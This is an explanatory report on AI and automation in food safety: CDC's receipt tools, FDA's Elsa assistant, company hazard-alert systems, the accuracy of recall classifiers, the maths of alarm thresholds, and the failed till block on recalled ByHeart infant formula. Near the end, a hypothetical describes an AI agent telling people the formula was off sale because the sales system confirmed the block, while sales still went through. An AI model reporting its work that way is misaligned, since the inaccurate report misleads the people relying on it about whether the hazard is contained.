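CDC uses AI to read receipts and match food names when it investigates foodborne outbreaks. One tool, in operation since February 2024, turns the text of receipts into structured records, according to the entry *DCIPHER (SEDRIC) AIP for Advanced Foodborne Outbreak Investigation (Receipt Reading)* in HHS's 2024 inventory of AI uses. HHS's *DCIPHER (SEDRIC) AIP for Advanced Foodborne Outbreak Investigation (AI Summarization)* describes a companion tool that matches different names for the same food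 and summarises the results for epidemiologists working on multistate outbreaks. CDC also built its own module for investigating food vehicles, the foods that carry an infection, and has run it since May 2023, according to HHS's *DFWED Food Vehicle Investigation Module*.

The receipt tools inform recall decisions by giving epidemiologists a dashboard. The epidemiologists still have to interview patients, compare strains and follow invoices before anyone names a product. But the tools can influence the decision more than "inform" suggests, because an investigator who looks at a summary of 300 receipts will probably not read the receipts themselves. If the software has filed a salsa under tomatoes alone, the summary will leave out the peppers, which the patients had also forgotten.

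HHS labelled the receipt reader and the food vehicle module as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, under the categories that applied in 2024. The label is easy to defend for the receipt reader, which transcribes receipts, but harder to defend for the food vehicle module, because its output could help determine which food the government warns the public about.

### FDA's general assistants

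In June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff. Food Processing's *FDA Names its Self-Developed AI Tool Elsa* (2025) listed summarizing adverse events, comparing labels and helping with code among its possible uses. By December more than 70% of FDA staff were using it voluntarily. That month FDA added agentic tools. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI for Staffers* (2025) reported that these were also optional and were meant to help with tasks such as meeting management, product reviews before sale, monitoring for problems after sale, inspections and compliance.

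Several of those tasks could cover food. An agent might gather a firm's past inspections and complaints before FDA staff discuss a recall with that firm. However, FDA's release didn't specifically mention food safety, according to the news site Civil Eats, quoted in beSpacific's *FDA Expands Use of Advanced AI for Safety Reviews and Inspections* (2025).

On 6 May 2026 FDA announced Elsa 4.0, in which staff can build their own agents, and HALO, a data platform that combines more than 40 systems holding applications and submissions to FDA. Elsa is gradually gaining access to HALO, so staff can query the agency's data without uploading documents one by one. It is unclear how much this helps with food, because companies can sell most foods without applying to FDA for approval, unlike drugs and many medical devices. FDA did not mention recalls in the announcement, and it promised that human experts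 will check Elsa's inputs, its analysis and any use of its output. As FDA describes it, Elsa only informs staff decisions. Staff could let a custom agent do more, but there is no published example of one that can hold food or send a recall notice.

FDA's public statements don't fully describe how its staff use AI. Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, points out that officials had said FDA did not use AI for enforcement or other external communications. At the May conference, however, they acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional material. FDA staff may likewise use Elsa to summarise complaints or draft a recall document without the agency announcing it.

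Committees that decide how dangerous a recalled food is would have reason to be careful if they used AI. Musser told the conference that AI does not judge the quality of scientific evidence, which these committees need to do. It may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for the three being better studies. Its answer can also change when someone repeats the question.

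Some lawyers expect Elsa to affect recalls anyway. LexBlog (2025) predicted that using Elsa to scan safety reports for high-risk trends may lead to faster and more frequent recalls. That could well happen, but this is a forecast for clients and doesn't report any recall that Elsa prompted.

### What companies use

Companies usually make the first decision on a recall, so their software may matter more than the government's. Much less of it is public, since food companies, unlike federal agencies, don't have to publish inventories of their AI.

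The best-known example comes from Cargill, the meat and ingredients company. In November 2020 it had to recall locust bean gum, a thickener, that was contaminated with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas used to fumigate food. Sean Leighton, who runs food safety at Cargill, called it the most expensive recall of his 25-year career and believes the company could have avoided it. There were warning signs, but they were faint, and the data containing them was spread among researchers, commodity traders, regulatory staff and sales teams, with too much for any one person to read.

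Cargill therefore built its Hazard Alert System, which uses AI to connect such data and raise an alert. In May 2026 Leighton told an industry audience that AI had helped the company avoid 41 food safety incidents in a year and a half (Food Processing, *AI Helped Cargill Avoid 41 Food Safety Incidents*). That is more than two a month, so most of them must have been much smaller than the locust bean gum recall.

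The report does not explain how Cargill counted the avoided incidents. Such a count is difficult because someone has to judge what would have happened without the alert. For example, Cargill might have counted rejecting a contaminated delivery that its laboratory would have caught the next day anyway, or dropping a supplier whose product later proved to be fine. A useful count would also include false alarms and the problems the system missed in the same 18 months.

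The idea behind the system is still sound. People tend to miss weak signals scattered across departments, and software can read far more supplier notices and test results than a safety team can. The claim is decent evidence that Cargill uses the system and acts on its alerts, but it only weakly supports the figure of 41.

The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A uses a platform from Ancera to monitor the risk of *Salmonella* throughout its chicken supply chain. Steven Lyon, one of its food safety directors, told the same audience that AI is "great for awareness, but human beings must act on it". Both companies describe their systems as informing the people who make the decisions.

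Software made for the recall itself tends to be simpler. Trustwell's FoodLogiQ, for example, lets a company send recall notices to its suppliers and stores and track who has confirmed them. A person decides on the recall and tells the software to send the notice. The electronic sales block at a shop's till works automatically, but it applies a fixed rule after people have decided on the recall.

### What the government's inventories leave out

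The federal AI inventories should show what other AI the food agencies use and whether they consider it high-impact. Since 2025, agencies have had to apply that label, which brings extra safeguards, to AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on health and safety.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that HHS labeled only two of the nearly 450 entries in its 2025 AI inventory high-impact. One would verify the identity of adults who want to sponsor unaccompanied migrant children, and the other belongs to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Neither concerns food, so HHS did not consider any food use at FDA or CDC to be high-impact. HHS initially presumed that 13 more entries were high-impact, then decided they were not. In the cases FedScoop describes, HHS argued that the tool only extracted information and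 was not a principal basis for a decision. That argument would easily apply to CDC's receipt reader.

The number of AI uses listed at FDA is a poor measure of how much AI decides. It rose by 148% in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. But a significant share of the systems at FDA, CDC and two other health agencies had not yet gone into use. The count also includes work unrelated to food, such as a tool in FDA's entries in the 2024 HHS inventory that finds duplicate reports of drug side effects.

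Less is documented about AI use in meat and poultry recalls. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of the White House budget office's data for 2025, lists 162 AI uses at the Agriculture Department, four of them labeled high-impact. These totals cover the whole department, which also manages farm loans, forests and food aid, and they don't show whether any of the four belongs to FSIS. The department also publishes its own list, the *Super Intelligence Inventory*, as required by executive order.

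The department's list may well be incomplete, too. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined the 82 uses that the department listed as operational for 2024. The inspectors could not verify that figure because the department relied on each system's owners to report it once a year. They also requested assessments for eight uses that appeared potentially high-impact, but the department's technology office had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Of the 82 systems, 73 had gone into operation without the formal security authorisation that the department's rules require.

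The technology office agreed with the findings and promised to fix the problems, with deadlines between June and December 2026. Until it does, a missing label on an FSIS tool could mean either that someone judged the tool harmless or that nobody assessed it. Even a complete AI inventory would omit systems like PREDICT, because HHS says PREDICT contains no AI.

### Is any recall "AI-driven"?

FDA's *Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables* includes an item on modernising recalls, but the item does not mention AI. In it, FDA promises clearer messages to consumers, quicker sharing of confidential information with other regulators, and faster classification "through process improvements". Those improvements could include software, but the item is not evidence that FDA plans to use AI to classify recalls.

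Two other items mention AI. FDA intends to improve import screening with more data and "quantitative analytical techniques (AI/ML)". It also "will develop a plan for using AI-predictive models" on the large datasets that farms, factories, carriers and distributors generate. The second item commits FDA only to a plan, so the agency could fulfill it without using any models. Such models might one day identify a contaminated product before anyone falls ill, which would probably prevent more harm than classifying ongoing recalls faster.

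The table sorts the present uses by degree of delegation and by the kind of software.

| Degree | AI | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | CDC's receipt tools, Elsa, Cargill's alerts, Chick-fil-A's monitoring | |
| Recommends | FDA's sampling models, Taiwan's border models, probably FDA's choice of plants for one-day inspections | PREDICT, for higher-risk imports |
| Acts unless stopped | None of these | None of these |
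| Acts alone | None of these, unless FDA staff don't confirm the choice of plants | PREDICT, for low-risk imports; sales blocks at the till |

"AI-driven recall" is therefore a poor description of current practice. Published accounts attribute the milk powder, deli meat and lettuce recalls to laboratory tests, interviews and tracebacks. AI may have helped, for example by reading receipts, but people decided to recall the food.

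AI has more influence over which food gets examined and which doesn't. Companies could also be using tools that are more autonomous than the ones they have disclosed. For example, a warehouse system that holds suspicious lots by itself would be easy to build with current AI agents, and its owner would have little reason to announce it.

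## How accurate are the models, and when should they raise an alarm?

Software that helps choose which food people examine can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm over safe food. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe items that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe items that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right. (Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall", a term unrelated to food recalls.) Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is not very informative here. Nearly all food is safe, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right nearly every time.

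### Reading recall notices

*SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented test on recall texts, a contest in which teams received 6,644 recall notices in English, mostly from American, Australian, Canadian and British agencies between 2012 and 2022. Food experts had labelled each notice with its hazard and product. Teams trained their software on 5,082 notices, tuned it on 565 and competed on the other 997. In the easier half, the software had to sort hazards into ten broad categories, such as allergens or foreign bodies, and products into 22. In the harder half, it had to pick the exact hazard from 261 and the exact product from 1,256.

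Most entrants used transformers, neural networks that first learn from a large amount of general text how words depend on their context. Further training on the labelled notices adjusts the network to give the right category the highest score. The organisers' simplest baseline counted the words in a notice's title, gave more weight to words that few notices contain, and fed the result into a logistic regression.

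The notices are very unevenly spread. Allergens and biological hazards make up 71% of the training notices, while "migration", meaning chemicals that pass from packaging into food, has three examples. A program that recognised only the two big categories could reach 71% accuracy while getting the other eight wrong every time. The organisers therefore scored entries by macro F1. For a single category,

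F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If eight notices concern glass and the software labels ten notices as glass, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.6, its sensitivity is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so migration counts as much as allergens. The program that recognized only two of the ten categories could score no more than 0.2.

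Rasheed, Zarkoosh and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation to Improve Large Language Models*, reached 94.9% accuracy on the broad hazards but a macro F1 of only 0.78. Macro F1 is the better measure for food safety, since a rare hazard such as botulinum toxin can be among the deadliest. But it is unstable when categories are small, because a category's only notice in the test set can move the average over ten categories by 0.1.

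The contest's official score averaged the hazard and product results, and counted products only where the software got the hazard right. Papadopoulou, Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *BrightCookies at SemEval-2025 Task 9*, published separate scores for the models they tried. The last two rows of the table show their best score in each column.

| Macro F1 on the 997 test notices | Broad categories | Exact labels |
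|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression, combined score | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Best entry, combined score | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hazard alone (Papadopoulou and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Product alone (Papadopoulou and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.28 |

Software could thus identify the exact hazard fairly well but the exact product badly. Three quarters of the exact products have four notices or fewer, which gives a model almost nothing to learn from. To compensate, the leading teams had a language model write extra examples of the rare categories. Papadopoulou and colleagues instead created extra examples of rare hazards by inserting plausible words into existing notices. One model's correct predictions then rose from 261 to 277 for rare hazards but fell from 656 to 632 for common ones. Its macro F1 rose even though it made more mistakes overall.

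These scores are weak evidence of how the software would perform on social media, where Randl and colleagues suggest it could help to find food problems. An agency writes a recall notice after somebody has found the hazard, and the notice usually names it, so a high score shows that the software can extract a conclusion people have already reached. That would help a company sort other countries' recalls each morning, but it doesn't show whether the software could recognise a hazard from a vague complaint by a customer with stomach cramps.

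The contest also mixed old and new notices in training and testing, whereas software in use always faces notices written after its training ended. Models can do much worse on later records, as a study of medical device recalls found. Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, trained models to predict the risk class of 54,165 FDA recall records. Three models scored a macro F1 between 0.81 and 0.86 when the records were split at random. When the same models were trained on records from before May 2021 and tested on later ones, they scored between 0.36 and 0.49, and the model that had previously scored highest now scored lowest. About 87.5% of all the records were Class II, so a program that always answered "Class II" would score about 0.31.

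Atalay and Yigit-Sert offer two explanations for the drop but can't separate them. Recalls may have changed over time, or the random split may have put records from the same recall on both sides, so that the models had in effect seen some of the answers. FDA also numbers food recalls product by product, so a random split could inflate a food model's score in the same way, though the size of the drop may differ between food and device recalls. There is little reason to trust a score from a random split until someone repeats the test on later records.

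There is no known published test of 2026's language models on food recall notices. They would very probably beat the 2025 contest scores, since several of the contest models were small even by 2025 standards. The two that Rasheed and colleagues trained have 125 million and 248 million parameters. But better models won't classify every notice correctly. The contest included some notices that no entry classified correctly, and Randl and colleagues suspect that a few of these lack the necessary information.

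*Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) describes the closest 2026 test, of a classifier that marks restaurant reviews as a safety risk or not relevant. On 30 reviews, it caught 16 of 17 real risks and raised two false alarms, both over mild indigestion. The review it missed mentioned only an "unpleasant smell". With 17 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 71% to almost 100%, and the paper treats the test as an initial check. The UK Health Security Agency tried AI on restaurant reviews in 2025 and found it promising but not ready for routine use, according to Food Safety Magazine.

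### Tracing *Salmonella* by its genes

Only about 5% of *Salmonella* illnesses belong to a known outbreak. Usually, nobody learns which food caused the rest. A team from CDC, FDA and the Agriculture Department built a model to estimate the food source from the bacterium's DNA. It is based on the idea that *Salmonella* populations in chickens differ genetically from those in pigs or on vegetables, so a patient's strain carries traces of its source.

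Rose, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution of Salmonella enterica to Food Sources by Using Whole-Genome Sequencing Data*, trained the model on 18,661 Salmonella samples from 15 kinds of food or food animal. Software recorded which variant each sample had at thousands of places in the genome. The model is a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random selection of the samples and applies a series of tests to the variants. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability for each food.

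The headline accuracy of 91% covers only the four fifths of samples for which the model gave one food a probability above 0.50. On all samples, it was right 81% of the time. Rose and colleagues calculated both figures by testing each sample using only the trees in the model's forest that had not trained on it. When they held back a quarter of the data entirely, accuracy was 74%. Accuracy also varied widely by food. Across all samples, the model was right for 95% of those from chicken, 29% of those from dairy and 10% of those from game. Chicken supplied nearly a third of the training data, even after the team had discarded half of the chicken samples, while dairy supplied 1%.

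The researchers then applied the model to 6,470 patients whose source of infection was unknown. For 44% of them, no food scored above 0.50, compared with 20% of the food samples, so the patients' bacteria were evidently harder to classify than those in the test. Part of the reason may be that about a third of *Salmonella* infections don't come from food, and the model had no category for sources such as reptiles or ponds. Of the infections it did assign to a food, it attributed 46% to chicken, whereas estimates from outbreaks attribute only 17% to poultry. Nobody can tell from these data which figure is more accurate, because the patients' true sources are unknown.

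The model could help investigators decide what to ask patients about first. It can't justify a recall by itself, because "vegetables" doesn't identify a product or a lot, and the category is too broad to separate the tomatoes from the peppers in the 2008 outbreak. Rose and colleagues describe support for outbreak investigations as a future use that needs more research.

### Choosing what to inspect

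FDA has tested its import models more realistically. From 2021 onwards, it had several models make predictions about supply chains, kept those predictions from influencing anyone, and compared them with its laboratory results whenever staff happened to take a sample. It did the same for inspections of domestic plants. FDA published the first four columns below in 2023, and the last two are calculated from them.

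| Model | Samples or inspections | Accuracy | Violations among flagged | Violations overall | Ratio | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful bacteria | 3,726 | 73% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 1.6 | about 43% |
| Toxic elements | 1,355 | 78% | 18.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 | about 27% |
| Decomposition | 2,133 | 73% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 2.5 | about 71% |
| Antibiotics | 977 | 91% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 | about 15% |
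| Domestic inspections | 2,786 | 83% | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.6 | about 44% |

All five models found violations at a higher rate than the overall rate, by more than chance would explain. "Roughly double" is a fair summary of the detailed evidence. No model reached three times the overall rate, so these figures don't support a claim that FDA's models find violations at three to five times the usual rate. A later, undated set of FDA slides gives a range of two to five times but doesn't identify which model reached five.

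The implied sensitivities are less impressive. If *a* is the accuracy, *b* the overall violation rate and *v* the rate among flagged samples, the model must have flagged a share *f* = (1 − *b* − *a*)/(1 − 2*v*) of the samples, and its sensitivity, the share of violations it caught, was *vf*/*b*. For harmful bacteria, that means it flagged about 27% of the samples and caught about 43% of the violations. This assumes that FDA calculated the overall rate from the same samples. Rounding makes each figure approximate, but it could not plausibly account for the low sensitivity.

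The same row shows how misleading accuracy can be. The bacteria model was 73% accurate, but a worthless model that never flagged anything would have been 96.6% accurate.

For decomposition, FDA also tested a model on historical records that it had held back, and found a sensitivity of 74.3% and a specificity of 72.2%. Those numbers would predict that 11.4% of flagged samples violate the rules when 4.6% of all samples do. The figure in the later comparison was 11.3%. So here, unlike with the device recalls, the historical test was a good guide to performance on new samples. (FDA's slide gives a precision of 22.4% for the historical test, which doesn't fit its stated violation rate of 5.5%. The precision should have been about 13%.)

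FDA can't tell from any of this how much contaminated food is in the shipments that nobody samples. Its staff choose samples partly because something looks suspicious, so both the overall rate and the missed violations describe suspicious food. The pilot that compared PREDICT, the new model and expert choice on 2,000 samples would show which method finds the most violations, but no results are known to have been published. Even that pilot had no group chosen purely at random. If one in 1,000 unflagged shipments were contaminated, FDA would need to test about 3,000 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

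European researchers have used the EU's food alerts instead. Nogales, Díaz Morón and García-Tejedor (2020), in *Food safety risk prediction with Deep Learning models using categorical embeddings*, trained neural networks on alerts from 2004 to 2018 and, properly, tested them on later alerts, from 2019. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 93%, depending on whether the network was predicting the product, the hazard or the action the authorities took. But the data included no safe shipments, so the networks could learn what kind of problem an alert concerned but not whether a shipment had a problem at all.

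One of the best-designed experiments is still an older test of FINDER, a system from Google and Harvard that used people's web searches and phone locations to look for restaurants that were making customers ill. FINDER estimated whether each search was about food poisoning, identified the restaurants the searchers had visited in the previous three days, and calculated the share of each restaurant's visitors who had later made such a search. Las Vegas and Chicago each received a list of suspect restaurants every morning for a few months in 2016 and 2017. The inspectors didn't know which of their visits came from the list.

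Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learned epidemiology*, report that inspectors found 69 of the 132 restaurants FINDER flagged unsafe (52.3%), compared with 24.7% of 10,786 others. They describe FINDER's restaurants as 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe, but that figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for city and restaurant type. The ratio of the two percentages is 2.1, similar to the ratio for FDA's models. FINDER's advantage is smaller when compared with complaint-driven inspections in Chicago (52.1% versus 39.4%).

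FINDER may have outperformed complaints because it took earlier meals into account, while people tend to blame the last place they ate. In 38% of cases, it attributed the illness to a restaurant other than the one the person had visited most recently, but that figure is the model's own estimate and nobody confirmed it patient by patient. Inspectors were also looking for health code violations, which are not the same as contaminated food. The experiment couldn't measure how many unsafe restaurants FINDER missed, and it didn't involve choosing products to recall.

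### Why most alerts are false

Precision depends on both the model and how rare the hazard is. In the test of restaurant reviews, 17 of the 30 reviews described a real risk, and the classifier's precision was 89%. If only one review in 100 described a real risk and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 6%, because there would be far more harmless reviews to misclassify.

An invented example on a larger scale shows how this affects the people who follow up the alerts. A company or agency screens a million records, such as complaints or shipments, and 1,000 of them involve a real hazard. It can run the same model at either of two settings.

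| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99.8% |
| Hazards caught | 900 | 700 |
| Hazards missed | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.3% | 26% |

At the looser setting, the model wrongly flags only 2% of the 999,000 safe records, but that makes 19,980 false alerts, while it correctly flags 900 hazards. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 3,480 hours, nearly two years of work for one person. The stricter setting reduces this to about 450 hours but misses 200 more hazards.

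Neither the 4.3% nor the 26% shows which is better, because that depends on how much harm false alarms and missed hazards do. An alert that is wrong 19 times out of 20 may be well worth having if it is easy to check and the hazard can kill.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a record has a probability *p* of involving a real hazard. Let *F* be the cost of acting when the food is safe, and *M* the extra cost of missing a hazard compared with acting on it. If the company acts, it wastes *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when

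(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If *F* = 10 and *M* = 500, in the same unit, the threshold is 10/510, or about 2%. Acting is therefore justified when food has a 3% chance of being unsafe, even though it is 97% likely to be safe.

The stricter setting is better, even though 4.3% of alerts at the looser setting are real, which is above the 2% needed to justify acting. Compared with the stricter setting, the looser one adds 18,182 alerts, of which 200, or 1.1%, are real. That is below 2%, so as a group the extra alerts aren't worth acting on. Missed hazards and needless actions together cost 249,800 at the looser setting and 169,980 at the stricter one.

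Now suppose the action is a hold that costs 1 instead of 10. The threshold drops to 1/501, or 0.2%, and the extra alerts are well above it. The looser setting now costs 69,980 and the stricter one 151,998. The model and the data are the same, and only the cost of acting has changed. A company that uses one alarm threshold for everything from a phone call to a public recall will therefore set it wrong for most of those actions.

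It makes sense to begin with an inexpensive action, such as holding a lot, and use the time to learn more. For example, a 1% chance of contamination is enough to justify a hold but is below the 2% threshold for a recall. Suppose the company tests the held lot with a test that detects nine in ten contaminated lots and wrongly flags one in 100 clean ones. A positive result raises the probability of contamination to 48%, and the company should recall whatever it has already sold from the lot. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.1%, and the company should release the hold. If the bacteria are clumped, as in milk powder, and the test detects only half of contaminated lots, a negative result leaves the probability at 0.5%, which is still above the hold threshold, so the company should sample again.

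A hold can also do harm, since a week's hold destroys lettuce and a long hold on infant formula can leave shops without any. *M* also changes over time, because it should include only the harm that action can still prevent. By day 21 in the earlier example of the contaminated packs, customers had eaten seven eighths of the fresh food. If *M* falls in proportion, from 500 to 62.5, the threshold for a recall rises from 2% to 14%. A company that waits for stronger evidence therefore also needs stronger evidence to justify a recall, which is a good argument for early holds.

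The rule also needs a real probability, meaning that about two in 100 of the records that score 2% should turn out to be hazardous. Many models don't produce one. PREDICT ranks shipments against one another by percentile, so a shipment in the 98th percentile may well have a 3% chance of violating the rules. Both the *Salmonella* model and the device recall models gave extra weight to rare categories during training, which helps them detect those categories but can distort the probabilities. Somebody has to compare the scores with later outcomes before using them in the rule.

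Finally, the rule works only if there are enough people to act on every alert that passes. FDA has far too few for the import lines its models flag. With too few people, it makes sense to start with the alerts that have the highest expected benefit and work down, so the budget determines the threshold in practice.

### Putting a cost on deaths

*F* is fairly easy to estimate in dollars. *M* includes deaths, and people disagree about whether and how to price them.

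US agencies usually put a dollar value on preventing a death by using the value of a statistical life, which they derive largely from wages. If workers accept an extra risk of death of one in 10,000 for an extra $1,000 a year, then 10,000 such workers receive a total of $10 million for one expected death. The agencies' current values are somewhat higher. The next table uses $10 million per death, the 2011 industry estimate of $10 million for the direct cost of a recall, and an invented figure of $100,000 for a hold on one lot. It leaves out illnesses that people survive, so the true thresholds would be lower.

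| Action | Threshold if a miss costs one life | Threshold if a miss costs four lives |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, $100,000 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Public recall, $10 million | 50% | 20% |

Many people would find the 50% threshold shocking, because it implies that a firm should leave food on sale when there is a 40% chance that it will kill someone. One objection is that the wage figures come from workers who knew about a risk and took money for it, while someone who eats contaminated liverwurst did neither. On that view, a food company has no right to trade a customer's life against its own costs at the same rate, and *M* should be much higher.

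People also disagree about whether *M* should count years of life lost instead of deaths. Counting years would lower *M* for a *Listeria* outbreak in a nursing home and raise it for contaminated infant formula. Some economists think this is obviously right, because a death at 90 takes away fewer years than a death at one. Opponents say it treats old people's lives as worth less. The Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for the lives of people over 70 in some analyses but stopped in 2003 after protests.

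Any alarm threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless action, even if the person setting it refuses to put a price on lives. Rearranging the rule gives *M*/*F* = (1 − *t*)/*t*, where *t* is the threshold, *M* is the harm from a missed hazard and *F* is the harm from a needless action. Someone who sets the threshold at 10% is treating a missed hazard as nine times as bad as a needless action, and someone who leaves it at 50%, a common default in software, is treating the two as equally bad. Rose and colleagues chose 0.50 partly because it was easy to explain, which is reasonable for estimating where infections come from. The same threshold would be indefensible for an alarm about food that people are about to eat, unless a needless action were as bad as a missed hazard.

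It is better to write the ratio down, so that others can challenge it, than to leave it hidden in a setting. It also matters who chooses the ratio, because a company bears the full cost of a needless recall but may pay for only part of the harm from a missed hazard. Many patients never learn what made them ill and so never sue. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set *M* too low and its threshold too high, even if its model is perfectly accurate.

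## Why did recalled infant formula stay on sale despite electronic blocks?

On 16 November 2025, a Target store in New Hampshire sold a can of ByHeart infant formula, five days after ByHeart recalled all its products because of botulism. Target says it had already put an electronic sales block on the cans, which should have prevented the sale at the till. FDA has explained fairly well why shops left the formula on their shelves, but nobody has publicly explained why the sale went through.

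### Two weeks in November

Infant botulism begins when a baby swallows spores of the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The spores grow in the gut and produce a toxin that weakens the muscles, sometimes including those used for breathing. A programme in California's health department supplies the treatment for the whole country and asks what each patient has eaten. In late October 2025 its staff noticed that three sick newborns had all drunk ByHeart formula (Chung, Barash and colleagues, *Multistate Infant Botulism Outbreak Associated with Powdered Infant Formula*, 2026). They alerted CDC and FDA on 5 November. ByHeart made about 1% of the formula sold in the United States, but CDC found that 15 of the 36 formula-fed infants treated since August had drunk ByHeart formula.

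ByHeart recalled two lots on 8 November. Parents of sick infants then reported having fed them formula from other lots, and on 11 November the company recalled all its formula, in both cans and single-serve packs. The wider recall was the right decision. According to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), a laboratory later found the bacterium that causes botulism in an unopened can from a third lot.

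Make Food Safe's *Retailers Who Left ByHeart Formula on Store Shelves After Recall* (2025), a law firm's summary of FDA's warning letter, reported that Target told FDA on 19 November that it had blocked the cans' stock code on the recall dates. States Newsroom's *Major retailers slow to remove recalled infant formula from shelves, FDA says* (2025) dated the block to 11 November and reported that it also covered the single-serve packs. On either account, the block should have been working when the New Hampshire store sold the can. An FDA investigator recorded the sale the next day.

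State inspectors visited a Target store in Arkansas on 20 November and found single-serve packs on the shelf under a "Sale!" sign offering $2 off from 16 to 22 November (Aleccia, 2025, *FDA accuses Walmart, Target, Kroger and Alberstons of botched botulism recalls*). Shops often plan discounts well ahead, so Target may have scheduled this one before the recall and failed to cancel it.

### What inspectors found on the shelves

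Federal, state and local inspectors checked shops more than 4,000 times and found recalled formula at over 175 locations in 36 states, FDA announced on 15 December. State and local staff did more than 3,500 of the checks, according to Food Safety News. The totals suggest a failure rate of about 4%, but they count visits rather than shops, and inspectors didn't choose the shops at random. Earlier, in the week of 17 November, Steven Mandernach, who runs the Association of Food and Drug Officials, said inspectors were finding recalled formula at a higher rate, about 10% of the stores they had checked (Healthbeat's *FDA delays left recalled baby formula on store shelves* (2025)).

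The FDA sent warning letters to four chains on 12 December. It redacted the number of stores from the published letters, so they show how widely the problem spread but not what share of each chain's stores had it.

| Chain | States | When inspectors found formula | Reply to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 21 | 12–26 November | It sold none after blocking its tills |
| Target | 20 | 12–20 November | No immediate reply |
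| Albertsons | 11 | 12–19 November | It had removed the formula |
| Kroger | 10 | 12–19 November | No immediate reply |

FDA's statements about how long the formula stayed on shelves conflict. In one announcement, FDA said that a shop had kept formula on sale for over three weeks after the recall began, which would mean until at least 29 November, but also that it had received no reports of formula on shelves since 26 November, 18 days after the first recall. On 23 January 2026, it wrote that it "continues to receive reports" of formula on shelves. That sentence closely matches one from early December, so FDA may have reused the earlier wording without updating it.

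FDA was also slow. Mandernach said it didn't fully share the lists of where the formula had gone with state and local officials until 14 November, nearly a week after the first recall. "We wasted almost a week," he told Healthbeat. The delay made it harder for inspectors to know where to look, but it doesn't excuse the chains. According to FDA's *Walmart, Inc* (2025) and *The Kroger Company* (2025), ByHeart notified both chains in writing on 8 November and again on 11 November. An effectiveness check that only confirmed head office had received the notice would have recorded a success.

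### Why shops didn't remove it

In a letter to the food industry, FDA (2025) said that staff at some shops didn't know about the recall. Others didn't know which lots it covered, although from 11 November it covered all of them. The first notice, for two lots, may have caused some of this confusion, because staff who had read it could reasonably think that the other cans were safe.

Some shops missed cans on shelves or in storage areas when they removed the recalled formula. Others kept receiving more recalled formula and put it out for sale, so a shelf that staff had cleared properly could be full again within days.

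In several cases, shops put returned cans back on sale. This is an especially bad failure because a recall encourages parents to return cans, and the better the public notice works, the more cans they return. Customer service staff need to know that these aren't ordinary returns.

These explanations come mostly from what shop staff told inspectors. FDA did not publish how often each problem occurred, so nobody can tell from its letter whether better notices or stopping deliveries would have removed more formula. None of the explanations accounts for the New Hampshire sale, because a working block should stop a sale even if the staff know nothing about the recall.

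### The unexplained block

Several failures could explain the sale. The block may not have reached that store's tills, or may have started later than Target believed. The block may have omitted the can's code. A cashier may have overridden the block, or entered the can by hand as a different item. Each failure needs a different remedy, such as a better data connection, a complete list of codes or a till that doesn't allow overrides.

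Target's records could probably narrow down the explanation, since they should show which code the till recorded, whether it displayed a warning and whether an employee approved the sale. Neither Target nor FDA has published such records. It is also unclear whether the block failed once or many times. The discount sign in Arkansas doesn't show that the block failed there, because a pack can sit under a sign even if the till blocks its sale.

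Walmart said it sold no recalled formula after blocking it at its tills. Inspectors reported formula on shelves in its stores, which is compatible with that statement because a till block stops sales but doesn't remove stock. But Walmart didn't tell reporters when it imposed the block, and nobody outside the company has published a check of its sales.

This was ordinary automation, so the failure isn't an example of an AI error or evidence of how well AI can detect contaminated food. It also gives no reason to think AI would have prevented the sale. A fixed rule could have cancelled the discount by comparing the week's promotions with the list of recalled products.

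The case matters for AI that acts on its decisions because an AI agent would rely on the same tills to stop sales. Suppose an agent had read ByHeart's notice correctly, blocked the right code within a minute and received confirmation from the sales system. If it had then reported that the formula was off sale, it would have been wrong in New Hampshire. A refused sale is stronger evidence that a block works than confirmation that a computer has accepted it.

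### Did the delay make any infant ill?

The final count is 48 infants in 17 states, 28 with confirmed and 20 with probable botulism. All 48 went to hospital and none died. The count was 51 in December, but doctors later diagnosed three of those infants with other illnesses. CDC declared the outbreak over on 26 February 2026.

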